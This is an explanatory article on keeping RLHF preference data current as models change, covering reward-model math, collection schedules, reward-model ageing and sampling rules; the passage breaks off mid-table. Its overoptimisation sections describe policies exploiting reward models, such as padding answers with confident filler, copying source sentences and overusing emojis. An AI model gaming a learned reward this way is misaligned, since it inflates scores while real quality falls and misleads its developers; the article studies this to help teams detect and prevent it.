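# Keeping Preference Data Current as a Model Improves

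## The feedback loop and the data it runs on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as the clarity of an explanation or the kindness of a reply. Annotators compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with this method. The study's annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

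Developers seldom run RLHF only once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which teams keep revising the human judgements, the reward model trained on them and the prompts they test on. Each round changes the language model, and therefore the answers that annotators need to judge.

### From two poems to an updated model

In *Lecture 8* of his online course on RLHF, Lambert asked two commercial chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in neat rhyming couplets, while the other rhymes more loosely and mentions the fish's supposed three-second memory. Neither is correct or incorrect, so a developer who wants better poems has to ask people which ones they prefer.

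Suppose both poems came from a single model in training, the policy. An annotator reads the prompt and the two poems and marks A as better. The prompt, the two responses and that mark make up a preference pair. Teams vary the question somewhat. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed annotators four responses at a time to get more information from each reading of a prompt. Lambert reports that early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Before training, though, almost everyone reduces the answer to one chosen and one rejected response, which discards how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen one.

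The reward model's job is to turn such choices into scores. It is usually a language model whose last layer puts out a single number instead of the next word. Its training rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two poems, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the score difference. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.5 and B a score of 1.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, so only the difference between scores is meaningful. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one reward model over several public datasets and found that in one of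 them even the chosen responses averaged −4.23, compared with −8.41 for the rejected ones.

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices more probable. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives the annotator's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if she picked B. The size of the gradient on the score difference is one minus that probability, so it is 0.27 when the label matches the prediction and 0.73 when it doesn't. Surprising labels, including mistaken ones, therefore change the reward model most. With many annotators per pair, the score difference comes to reflect how they split: if 73 out of 100 prefer A, the best-fitting difference is about 1. With only one label, the pair's data can't show whether annotators would agree almost unanimously or split almost evenly.

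The next stage needs no human input. The policy writes responses to a new set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues collected human rankings on about 33,000 prompts, then used 31,000 prompts without human labels for this stage. The annotator's choice between two goldfish poems therefore affects the policy only through what the reward model learned from it and from thousands of similar pairs.

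Most teams also hold the policy near its starting point. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score:

reward = r(response) − β × log(probability under the new policy / probability under the starting model)

With β at 0.1, the value used for summarising news articles, the penalty takes about 0.3 points off the score of a response that has become twenty times as likely as it was at the start. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy in the range of responses where the reward model's scores are still valid.

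One round consists of collecting labels, retraining the reward model and updating the policy. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the policy on the preference pairs. These methods still need the same human judgements.

### Guidelines, rubrics and gold sets

An annotator choosing between two poems follows annotation guidelines, the written instructions for judging responses. A laboratory and its data vendor agree on these in detail, and according to Lambert outsiders normally never see them. Guidelines control what annotators count as better, so an omission can matter a great deal. In the summarisation experiment of Ziegler and colleagues, the instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying. The resulting policy copied whole sentences from the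 source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, and annotators preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries by a wide margin. Copying is an easy way to stay accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some annotators checked for copying because it was quick. Nobody tested whether mentioning copying in the instructions would have been enough to prevent it.

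A rubric breaks the judgement of a response into criteria that a person or an automated grader scores separately. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines it as a set of criteria conditioned on a prompt, each covering a distinct aspect of quality. For the goldfish prompt, the criteria might be whether the text is a poem, whether it is short and whether the fish seems optimistic. A rubric of this kind applies to one prompt, while the guidelines typically cover a whole labelling project. A grader can use it to score a single response without comparing it to another.

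A gold set is a collection of carefully labelled items, usually labelled by experts who had time to discuss them. Teams use it to check annotators, reward models and automated graders, and they retrain or drop annotators who keep departing from the gold labels. The two goldfish poems would make a poor gold item because sensible people may never agree about them. Ziegler and colleagues labelled about a hundred comparisons themselves, which gave them something close to a gold set, but they used these mainly to teach the task to their vendor, Scale AI.

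The distinction matters when a team makes changes. If it rewrites the guidelines but not the gold labels, annotators who follow the new guidelines will start to fail the check against those labels. If it edits a rubric, automated scores shift even though the annotators' judgments haven't changed.

### One-off, online and batched collection

In one-off collection, which Ziegler and colleagues call offline, annotators judge only the starting model's responses, and the team uses those labels for all of training. In fully online collection, annotators keep judging the newest policy's responses while it trains. In batched collection, the team trains for a while, stops to gather labels on the new policy's responses, and repeats the cycle.

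Ziegler and colleagues built the fully online version. They trained each policy on two million sampled responses and retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. A schedule set how many labels they needed at each point, with three quarters of the labels beyond the initial stock due by the halfway mark. Training paused whenever the annotators fell behind, and the system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for them.

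Online data collection seems to have improved summaries. With 60,000 labels on each side, annotators preferred the online policy's summary to the one-off policy's for 65% of news articles and 64% of Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). The two policies did about equally well at continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, where 5,000 labels were enough. The results are noisy. Repeating a training run with human annotators is expensive, and in the same set of comparisons, annotators preferred a policy trained on 60,000 labels to one trained on 30,000 for only 40% of Reddit posts, which is hard to explain except as noise.

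The running of it was painful in several ways:

- **Software.** Labelling, reward-model training and policy training ran interleaved in one distributed system, and a bug in any of them broke the whole process.
- **Debugging.** The researchers could rarely work on one component alone. Often they had to switch to offline training to find a fault and then switch back.
- **Quality control.** Scale AI had to check its annotators' work at speed. By the time it identified a poor annotator, some of that person's labels might already have gone into the reward model, and the researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had ended.

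They put their failure to catch the copying problem down partly to this last difficulty.

Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches as a middle course. The team collects a batch of labels on the starting model's responses, trains the reward model, and freezes it while the policy trains. Then it collects another batch from the new policy and repeats. A batch can take days or weeks, which leaves time to check the labels before training on them. The team can still retrain the reward model from scratch on all the data collected so far, because human labels are too expensive for the dataset to become unmanageably large. Ziegler and colleagues based this advice on experience, but they had not run the batched version themselves, and the support they cited was a simulation by Li and colleagues in a restricted dialogue task.

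Later practice still looks much like this. Ouyang and colleagues describe comparison and training as steps that a team can repeat on its current best policy, but most of their own comparisons came from earlier models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so their process was in effect close to one-off. Lambert writes that a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000 and delivers the data in several batches, and that teams throw away much of the earliest data while they are still working out their goals and method.

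### What human preferences are for in 2026

Much of the training signal for a current model comes from automated sources rather than annotators. A program can check a mathematical answer or run code against tests, and a language model can grade much of what remains. Chang and colleagues, at Amazon, trained their model in eight stages, with the most checkable rewards near the start. RLHF came last because a learned reward is the easiest to exploit, and they wanted to expose the policy to it for as short a time as possible.

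That stage used no new human labels. The team took prompts from HH-RLHF, an older public preference dataset, set its human labels aside, and used an openly available reward model to score the policy's own responses to 75,815 prompts. On Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. So a team can get a useful preference stage without hiring annotators, but that stage is subject to the limits of someone else's reward model. When Chang and colleagues tried the more varied prompts of HelpSteer3, another public dataset, the reward model could not score the responses reliably, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions.

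According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output a single score. Instead, the policy itself acts as the judge, using rubrics, and training it to judge needed "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

Human preferences now influence models partly through automated judges, which are trained to match them. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one such judge in unusual detail. Its reward model is a large language model that reasons about two responses in writing, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is far superior) to 6 (the second is far superior). NVIDIA trained it on HelpSteer3, a subset of the votes that visitors cast on the Arena comparison site, and synthetic safety data. The training penalty is the distance between the model's answer and the label. If the label has scores of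 4 and 3 and a ranking of 2, and the model answers 5, 3 and 1, it loses one point for the first score and one for the ranking. It loses ten points for a badly formatted answer.

Preferences can also shape rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a rubric for each research question, rewarding it mainly for rubrics that favour the report people preferred. On preference pairs held out of training, methods with question-specific rubrics agreed with people more often than methods with general, handwritten ones. *JudgmentBench* (2026) still describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks where answers can't be verified.

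Preferences remain the main signal where the product is conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind Meta's user-made chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built fifteen versions in repeated cycles, starting in January 2024. Annotators either judged the last response in a finished conversation or chatted with a character live and compared two responses at every turn. Before training, the team filtered out pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to score responses on those features. The team also tried to learn from users' behaviour, but those signals stayed noisy after heavy filtering, and trained annotators remained the primary source of reward. The team changed the annotators' questions as new features and failures appeared, but always asked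 whether the response refused a request it should have met and whether it fell into a stock pattern.

Such detailed accounts are rare. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of modern training, and he can name very few open models whose developers released both the human labels and the method behind them. His best examples are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, which NVIDIA reuses across its own models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the preference data from the company's earlier Nemotron 3 Nano, which includes HelpSteer3.

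## Why preference data go out of date after a model update

After a developer updates a model, the policy writes different responses, and the reward model has to rank those. The update doesn't make the old labels wrong. An annotator who preferred one goldfish poem to another in March probably still does in June. But older preference pairs become less useful for ranking the new responses, for four reasons. The reward model has to score responses unlike those it learned from. The two responses in a new pair are closer in quality, so the label on them is less certain. The policy starts doing things that the annotation guidelines don't cover. Users also change what they ask for.

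These causes often occur together but need different fixes. More labels on the policy's current responses will help a reward model that has never scored such responses, but they will help much less if the guidelines don't tell annotators how to judge a new feature.

### Responses unlike the training data

Suppose annotators compare answers of 50 to 150 words and usually prefer the longer one, because the short ones leave things out. A simple reward model whose score rises linearly with length fits these choices well. The policy then learns to write answers of 400 to 600 words. At that length people prefer the shorter answer, but the reward model still scores the longer one higher, so it ranks most pairs the wrong way round. A million more labels on the short answers wouldn't correct this, because annotators usually prefer the longer answer in that range.

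Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the general form of this argument. Take the reward model that best fits pairs from the old policy and the one that best fits pairs from the new policy, and measure the loss of both on the new policy's pairs:

loss of the model fitted to old pairs ≥ loss of the model fitted to new pairs

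The gap exists because a reward model can't match human judgement everywhere, and training makes it most accurate on responses like its training examples. A shortage of data can't explain the gap, since both models have unlimited labels here. The two losses are typically equal only before the policy's first update. The inequality doesn't establish how large the gap is, and it could be small for a flexible reward model that learned from varied responses.

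Ackermann and colleagues also built a toy case in which the gap is large. An "answer" is a point on a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface over the square, and the reward model is a neural network with only four hidden units. At first the network ranked points near the starting policy accurately. As the policy moved away, its accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose for a while and then declined.

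*Investigating on RLHF methodology* (Kutalev and Markoff, 2024) describes a reward model that SaluteDevices trained on responses from other developers' models, including GPT-4 and versions of Llama and Mistral. On pairs of responses from the company's own model, the reward model's choices matched those of human assessors 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

Their breakdown by task suggests that the reward model's bias towards length carried over to responses from the company's model, but much of the rest of what it had learned did not. They balanced a training set so that the longer response was better in half of the pairs, then tested separately on pairs where the better response was longer and pairs where it was shorter. When the shorter summary was better, the reward model was right on 59% of held-out pairs from its own dataset but only 34% of pairs from the company's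 model. When the shorter translation was better, accuracy fell from 78% to 37%. When the longer summary was better, accuracy fell only from 78% to 72%. Swapping in another company's model is a bigger change than one round of training, so these figures probably overstate the effect of a routine update.

A reward doesn't always lose accuracy as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps on rewards from a language-model judge. The researchers checked the reward on all 25,600 responses in a run against an answer key that the judge never saw. On average, the reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, and it was never too high. But 100 steps is a short run, and a correct answer stays correct however the policy phrases it, while poems and advice have no such fixed standard.

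### Overoptimisation

Training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score well by mistake. Unfamiliar responses are therefore a bigger problem than they would be if the policy produced them at random. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that a shift in the policy's responses can make scores easier to exploit as well as less accurate.

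Suppose ordinary answers score 2.0 and deserve 2.0, but one answer in a thousand is padded with confident filler and scores 3.0 when it deserves 0.5. The average score and average quality both start at about 2.0. If training favours the padded answers until they make up half of the total, the average score rises to 2.5 while the average quality drops to 1.25.

A test set from before training would reveal almost nothing of the problem. Among 1,000 pairs of the starting policy's answers, about two would compare a padded answer with an ordinary one. The reward model would get both wrong, but this would lower its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. After training, half of all pairs compare a padded answer with an ordinary one.

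This is overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. It is hard to study with human annotators because every measurement of real quality needs new labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced a cheaper method that replaces the annotators with a large reward model, the reference reward model. This model labels pairs of responses, and a smaller reward model learns from those labels. The policy then trains on the smaller model's scores, while the reference model's scores serve as the measure of real quality. Overoptimisation appears as a widening gap between the two scores.

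Ackermann and colleagues used the same set-up for their experiments on summaries and chatbot answers. It isolates the effect of unfamiliar responses well because the reference reward model's standards stay the same throughout. For the same reason, it leaves out much of what happens in a real project, where guidelines may change and new annotators may join partway through.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) looked for overoptimisation without a reference model. They split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half, then trained the policy on one model's scores and used the other as a check. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the check. Larger reward models were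 more robust to overoptimisation than smaller ones. However, both halves of the data came from the same pool of responses, so the two models probably shared many errors, which the check can't reveal. Quality may therefore have started to fall before the scores diverged.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the damage but doesn't make the reward model more accurate. Proposed remedies include reweighting the old pairs and, in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), giving the reward model access to the policy's internal states. A more direct remedy is to collect new labels as the model improves, as Meta did for Llama 2. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) calls this crucial for keeping reward models "within distribution", meaning within the range of responses they learned from.

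### Pairs that are closer in quality

Early in a project, one response in a pair often has an obvious fault, such as ignoring the question. Later, both responses may be good, and annotators have to choose based on tone or a small omission. Their choices are then harder to predict, even for a perfect reward model.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 73% of annotators prefer the better response when the two scores differ by 1, but only 55% do when they differ by 0.2. Even a reward model that always picks the better response would agree with a randomly chosen annotator only 73% or 55% of the time. Measured accuracy therefore falls as the responses in a pair become closer in score, however good the reward model is.

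In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported reward-model accuracies of 74%, 70% and 67% on successively better distributions of responses. They collected the data first from their initial models, then from models whose answers an early reward model had helped to select, and finally from models retrained about once a week on fresh feedback. Accuracy would fall in this way if the responses in each pair became closer in quality, but also if they became less familiar to the reward model. The three figures alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

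Llama 2's annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred the response they chose, and the share of near-ties rose over 14 weekly batches. Touvron and colleagues reported their helpfulness reward model's accuracy at each strength of preference. Together, these results allow a rough calculation. The accuracies in the table below are from the Llama 2 paper, but the two mixes of pairs are invented for illustration.

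| Strength of preference | Reward model's accuracy | Earlier mix | Later mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 30% | 10% |
| Better | 67.5% | 30% | 25% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 25% | 35% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 15% | 30% |
| **Average accuracy** | | **67.9%** | **62.7%** |

The earlier average is 0.30 × 80.7 + 0.30 × 67.5 + 0.25 × 60.9 + 0.15 × 54.7, or about 67.9%. With the later mix, average accuracy falls by about five points to 62.7%, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

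A team that looked only at average accuracy might conclude that its reward model had decayed and retrain it, which wouldn't restore the average. Breaking accuracy down by preference strength helps avoid this mistake. If accuracy holds steady within each row, the pairs have changed, but if it falls among the clear preferences, where annotators mostly agree, the reward model is making new mistakes.

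Old labels also become less relevant as the policy's responses get closer in quality. A pair in which one response ignores the question trains the reward model to penalise that fault. Once the policy has stopped making that mistake, the penalty rarely affects which of its responses scores higher. The team now needs labels on finer distinctions, which are noisier, so it may need more of them for the same gain.

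### Behaviours that the guidelines never addressed

Some updates give the policy abilities it lacked when annotators made their judgements. The best-documented examples come from CharacterFlywheel, the project behind Meta's user-made chat characters. The project optimises engagement, which Meta measures in week-long tests on randomly chosen users. Engagement breadth is how regularly people engage with the characters, and engagement depth is how much they engage when they do. Annotators accordingly rank responses by how engaging they are, not by how accurate or useful they are.

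From version 9, users could ask a character for a picture, and from version 10 the model could also send one without being asked. Earlier preference pairs compared text with text, so they contained no evidence on whether a picture would improve a given moment in a conversation. Annotators now also had to judge whether an image was appropriate at that turn and whether the instructions passed to the image generator reflected the conversation so far. Nie and colleagues considered these judgements so subjective that they had several people review each example and kept only the examples on which reviewers showed high agreement.

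Before a team collects preference data on responses with pictures, the reward model will still score those responses, but nothing in its training supports the scores. The team can't tell this from the scores alone.

A behaviour can also become a problem just by becoming common. The share of CharacterFlywheel responses with emojis jumped in versions 11 and 12. An emoji can make a single message warmer, but Nie and colleagues found that heavy use came across as templated and inauthentic. They changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data for versions 13 to 15, and emoji use fell. An annotator who compares two replies in one conversation is unlikely to notice a habit that spans thousands of them. Even if she is right to prefer the reply with the emoji every time, the policy can end up using far too many.

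In both cases, collecting more labels under the old instructions would have repeated the problem. The team had to decide what it wanted before annotators could label for it.

### Prompts that change

A reward model scores a response in relation to its prompt, so its scores can also be wrong when the prompts are unfamiliar. CharacterFlywheel's first seven versions went through internal testing and small trials. After the launch in July 2024, conversations came from the general public, in more languages and with more varied aims. Some users wrote in Hindi and got replies in English. Nie and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward model, which scored English replies too highly, and collected extra preference pairs to correct it. These pairs, together with new training examples for the policy, cut the failure rate on a deliberately hard test set from 75% to 1.5%.

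Updating a chat model can change the prompts it receives, even if users behave as before, because the prompt for each new response includes the whole conversation so far, and the model wrote half of it. Those earlier turns can strongly influence the next response, as Nie and colleagues found when they tried to reduce emojis. They stripped every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so that it couldn't reward them. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

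They also measured the effect of old prompts. Starting from one checkpoint, they trained one policy on prompts from conversations with the latest model and another on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test on real users, the policy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher breadth. This is unusually direct evidence that the age of the prompts matters, but it comes from a single comparison and concerns prompts for policy training rather than labels for the reward model. It also doesn't show whether the users' messages or the model's own earlier turns made the difference.

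### Four reward models and four batches

CharacterFlywheel also provides the most detailed published record of reward models ageing. Nie and colleagues trained four reward models in late 2024, each on all the preference data up to a certain date, and tested each one on four dated batches. Each cell in the table below shows accuracy on finished conversations (static data), followed by accuracy on annotators' live chats (interactive data).

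| Reward model trained on data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 0.725 / 0.608 | 0.572 / 0.503 | 0.558 / 0.500 | 0.575 / 0.513 |
| 18 October | 0.715 / 0.634 | 0.721 / 0.644 | 0.557 / 0.510 | 0.555 / 0.521 |
| 18 November | 0.732 / 0.645 | 0.743 / 0.624 | 0.725 / 0.628 | 0.619 / 0.546 |
| 29 December | 0.742 / 0.644 | 0.735 / 0.631 | 0.754 / 0.648 | 0.742 / 0.669 |

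The September model scores 0.725 on its own static batch and between 0.56 and 0.58 on the three later ones. Guessing would score 0.5, and the model does little or no better than that on the later interactive batches. The October and November models show the same drop on batches that came after their training data.

Adding the new batches fixed the problem without making the reward model worse on the older data. The December model scores 0.742 on September's static batch, slightly above the September model's 0.725, so a single model could fit both the September labels and the later ones. In this project, "out of date" meant that the old labels were insufficient, and there is no sign that they had become wrong.

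The batches differ in more than the policy, so the table doesn't establish that the policy change made the September reward model out of date. The batches come from different periods of user traffic, the annotators' questions changed during the project, and different annotators may have worked on different batches. Nie and colleagues credit consistent guidelines for the compatibility of the batches, but they also describe adjusting those guidelines as the product changed.

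A batch's date isn't a reliable guide to which model wrote its responses, because the team either took alternative responses from a pool of models or had a model rewrite a response according to experts' instructions.

A narrowing quality gap within pairs probably explains little of the drop in accuracy. Each model scores about the same on its own latest static batch (0.725, 0.721, 0.725 and 0.742), whereas closer pairs should have lowered the scores even of reward models trained on the newest data. Steady drift in the policy doesn't fit very well either. If accuracy depended on how far the policy had moved, it should be lower on later batches, but the September model scores 0.572 on a batch from 25 days later and 0.575 on one from 97 days later. A sudden drop followed by a plateau suggests that each batch had its own peculiarities, perhaps in its prompts or annotators.

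Overlap between training and test data could also explain part of the drop on later batches. Nie and colleagues don't explain alongside the table how they kept test pairs separate from training pairs within a batch. If pairs from the same conversation ended up in both sets, a reward model would look better than it should on every batch it had trained on, which would exaggerate the drop.

A comparison with public datasets gives some reason to take this seriously. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim, either helpfulness or harmlessness. Their averages imply that a reward model trained on a different dataset's labels is about 5 points less accurate than one trained on the test dataset's own labels. The equivalent gap in Meta's October static batch is 15 points (0.721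 against 0.572). It would be surprising if two batches from one product, less than a month apart, differed more than datasets from separate organisations. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because what a reward model learns about engagement may transfer less well between datasets than what it learns about helpfulness.

Le and colleagues have the same difficulty explaining their own results. Prompts, response styles, annotation procedures and standards of judgement all differ between their datasets, and they leave separating these factors to future work.

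Meta has published no test that separates these causes, but a team that controls its own labelling could run one fairly cheaply. The team would have the September and December policies each write a pair of answers to the same 500 September prompts. One group of annotators would then judge both sets of pairs in the same week, without knowing which policy wrote which. If the September reward model did well on the September policy's pairs and badly on the December policy's, the change in policy would be the cause. If it did badly on both, the annotators or their instructions would be the likelier cause. Running the December policy on December's prompts as well would show the effect of the prompts. With 500 pairs in each set, the standard error on an accuracy near 57% is about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a 15-point drop.

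### Whether a pairwise model would last longer

All the reward models in Meta's table are pointwise, which means they score each response separately and then compare the scores. A pairwise model reads both responses together and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) argues that a pairwise model depends much less on which policy wrote its training data.

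Suppose that 73% of people prefer response A to response B, 73% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer A to C. No set of separate scores can reproduce all three figures. A score gap of 1 predicts 73%, so gaps of 1 between A and B and between B and C add up to a gap of 2 between A and C, which predicts 88%.

The scores therefore depend on which pairs the annotators saw. If the old policy produced mostly A–B and B–C pairs, the best-fitting scores are 2, 1 and 0. If it produced mostly A–C and B–C pairs, the best-fitting scores are 1, 1 and 0, and the reward model rates A and B as equal even though 73% of people prefer A. A pairwise model can learn the 73% preference for each pair, however often each one appears in the data.

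Munos and colleagues conclude that a team could keep a pairwise model from round to round and add new data, but would have to retrain a pointwise model from scratch. Their proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent human preferences perfectly, and it covers only prompts and responses that could have appeared in the training data. They acknowledge that a real pairwise model, trained on limited data, may still be less accurate where examples are scarce. After an update, examples are scarce for the new policy's responses. Their method penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, partly for situations where the preference model is more accurate near that reference.

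In the three-response example, a pairwise model that had never seen an A–B pair would have no direct evidence about that pair. If people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, a pointwise model with unlimited data and enough flexibility would recover the true scores from any policy's responses, so the pairwise model would have no advantage. A pairwise model also doesn't help with near-ties or features that the guidelines don't cover.

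There is little evidence on whether pairwise models stay accurate after a change of policy better than pointwise models do. The experiments of Munos and colleagues compare methods for training a policy to summarise text, and don't test whether a pairwise model stays accurate when the policy changes. Nie and colleagues trained both kinds of model. On pairs where three annotators agreed unanimously, the pairwise models were right about 72% to 73% of the time and the pointwise models about 71%, but all of those pairs came from one pool of data. Their results across dated batches cover only pointwise models, which seem to have learned from each new batch without losing accuracy on the old ones. Retraining a pointwise model on the combined data may therefore be less of a problem than the argument for pairwise models implies. Le and colleagues also point out that a pairwise model is awkward to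 use where each response needs its own score.

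## Deciding when to collect, what to sample and what to keep

A team with an updated policy and a limited annotation budget has to decide when to collect labels, which prompts and responses to send to annotators, and how much of its old data to keep using. Researchers have studied and disagreed about the last decision the most.

### A fixed schedule or a trigger

Most projects that describe their timing collected labels on a schedule. Anthropic retrained its models about once a week on fresh feedback, and Llama 2's annotators worked in weekly batches. The four batches in Meta's test of ageing reward models are 25, 31 and 41 days apart. A schedule suits vendors, who have to book and train annotators in advance. But the team pays for a full batch even if the policy has barely changed, and has to wait for the next batch even if the reward model starts failing the day after the last one.

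Alternatively, the team can collect new data when the reward model's accuracy drops. At regular intervals, annotators compare a small sample of the current policy's responses, and the team checks how often the reward model picks the response they chose. If that rate falls too far, the team orders a full batch of comparisons.

Suppose the reward model was right on 72.5% of its latest batch, as Meta's was in September, and the team labels 400 new pairs a week. Each week's accuracy estimate then has a standard error of about 2.2 points. An alarm set two standard errors below 72.5%, at 68%, goes off by chance about once in 44 weeks. A 15-point drop sets it off almost every time, but a 5-point drop does so only slightly more than half the time. Weekly checks take 20,800 labels a year, as many as a large batch, while monthly checks take 4,800. The team can train on these labels after each check.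 The accuracy check should count only pairs on which annotators had a clear preference, because closer pairs lower accuracy even when the reward model is no worse.

In Meta's results, each of the first three reward models was 11 to 16 points less accurate on the next static batch than on its own batch, so a trigger would probably have gone off before every batch. The results don't show when in each interval accuracy fell. If it fell in the first week, the policy could have trained on a failing reward model for the rest of the month.

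The case for a trigger therefore rests on arithmetic rather than on a trial. A reasonable compromise is to schedule batches and use the checks to move them earlier or later. Nie and colleagues also monitor a signal that needs no new labels. They treat it as a warning of overoptimisation if their reward model scores the new policy's responses higher than the old policy's more than 65% of the time.

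### Which models supply the responses

The latest checkpoint is the obvious source of new responses, since the reward model will have to score responses like these next. Touvron and colleagues gathered new pairs from the most recent versions of Llama 2 before each round of training. They took the two responses in each pair from different variants of the model and varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. Both measures make the responses more likely to differ enough for an annotator to choose between them.

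This matters more as training goes on, because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic partly countered this loss of variety by giving annotators several model snapshots at once, from different points in training and different rounds.

There is less reason to collect new pairs in which both responses come from earlier versions of the model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that this amounts to reusing the old preference data at a higher cost. A pair that compares an old response with a new one contains information that pairs of only old or only new responses lack.

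Suppose annotators compare two old answers to a prompt, A and B, and two new answers, C and D. Their choices imply that A should score one point more than B, and C one point more than D. Scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D fit these choices. So do 1, 0, 6 and 5, which make the new answers far better than the old ones, and 6, 5, 1 and 0, which make them far worse. All three sets fit the labels equally well, so how the reward model scores the old answers relative to the new ones depends on what it has learned from other prompts. Labels comparing A with C would show which answer should score higher, and by how much. If the reward model wrongly scores the old answers higher, training may push the policy back towards an older and worse style.

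### PILAF's sampling rule

A team can also change how the current policy generates its two responses. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive a rule for this. They present it for direct preference optimisation (DPO), where the policy's own probabilities take the place of the reward model and imply a reward:

implied reward = β × log(probability under the current policy / probability under the starting model)

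A response that training has made more likely therefore has a positive implied reward.

For half of the pairs, PILAF takes both responses from the current policy, as most teams do. For the other half, it takes one response from an optimistic version of the policy, pushed further in the direction that training has already taken it, and one from a conservative version, pulled back towards the starting model. Neither version needs any training. A language model gives each possible next word a number called a logit, and words with higher logits are more likely. PILAF combines the logits of the two models it already has:

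optimistic logit = (1 + β) × current logit − β × starting logit

conservative logit = (1 − β) × current logit + β × starting logit

In a simplified example, the goldfish poem can continue with only two words, "bright" or "small". The current policy gives them logits of 3 and 2, so it picks "bright" 73% of the time. The starting model gave them logits of 1 and 2. With β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the optimistic logits are 3.2 and 2.0, which raise the chance of "bright" to 77%. The conservative logits are 2.8 and 2.0, which lower it to 69%. Each shift is small, but over a few hundred words the two responses can end up quite different.

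DPO adjusts the policy to predict annotators' choices, whereas developers want a policy that earns a high true reward without moving too far from the starting model. These goals can require changing the policy's parameters in different directions, a mismatch the rule is meant to correct. Feng and colleagues prove that their sampling scheme makes the two directions agree, apart from a second-order error, if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The proof applies to a fuller scheme that also weights each prompt. PILAF omits that scheme's normalising factors because they require a lot of computation.

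Their analysis also describes which comparisons are worth paying for. If annotators choose the better response with probability p, the information in a label is proportional to p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even split, 0.20 when 73% agree and 0.11 when 88% do. Besides being close in quality, the responses must differ in ways that would change the model's parameters, since a label on two near-copies teaches the model almost nothing.

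Feng and colleagues tested the rule on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a reference reward model in place of annotators. The last two columns of the table give the average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so higher is better. The two columns come from separate experiments and shouldn't be compared with each other.

| Method | Where the two responses come from | Generation cost per pair | Labels in one large batch | Labels at every training step |
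|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Both from the current policy | 2 | −13.68 | −7.11 |
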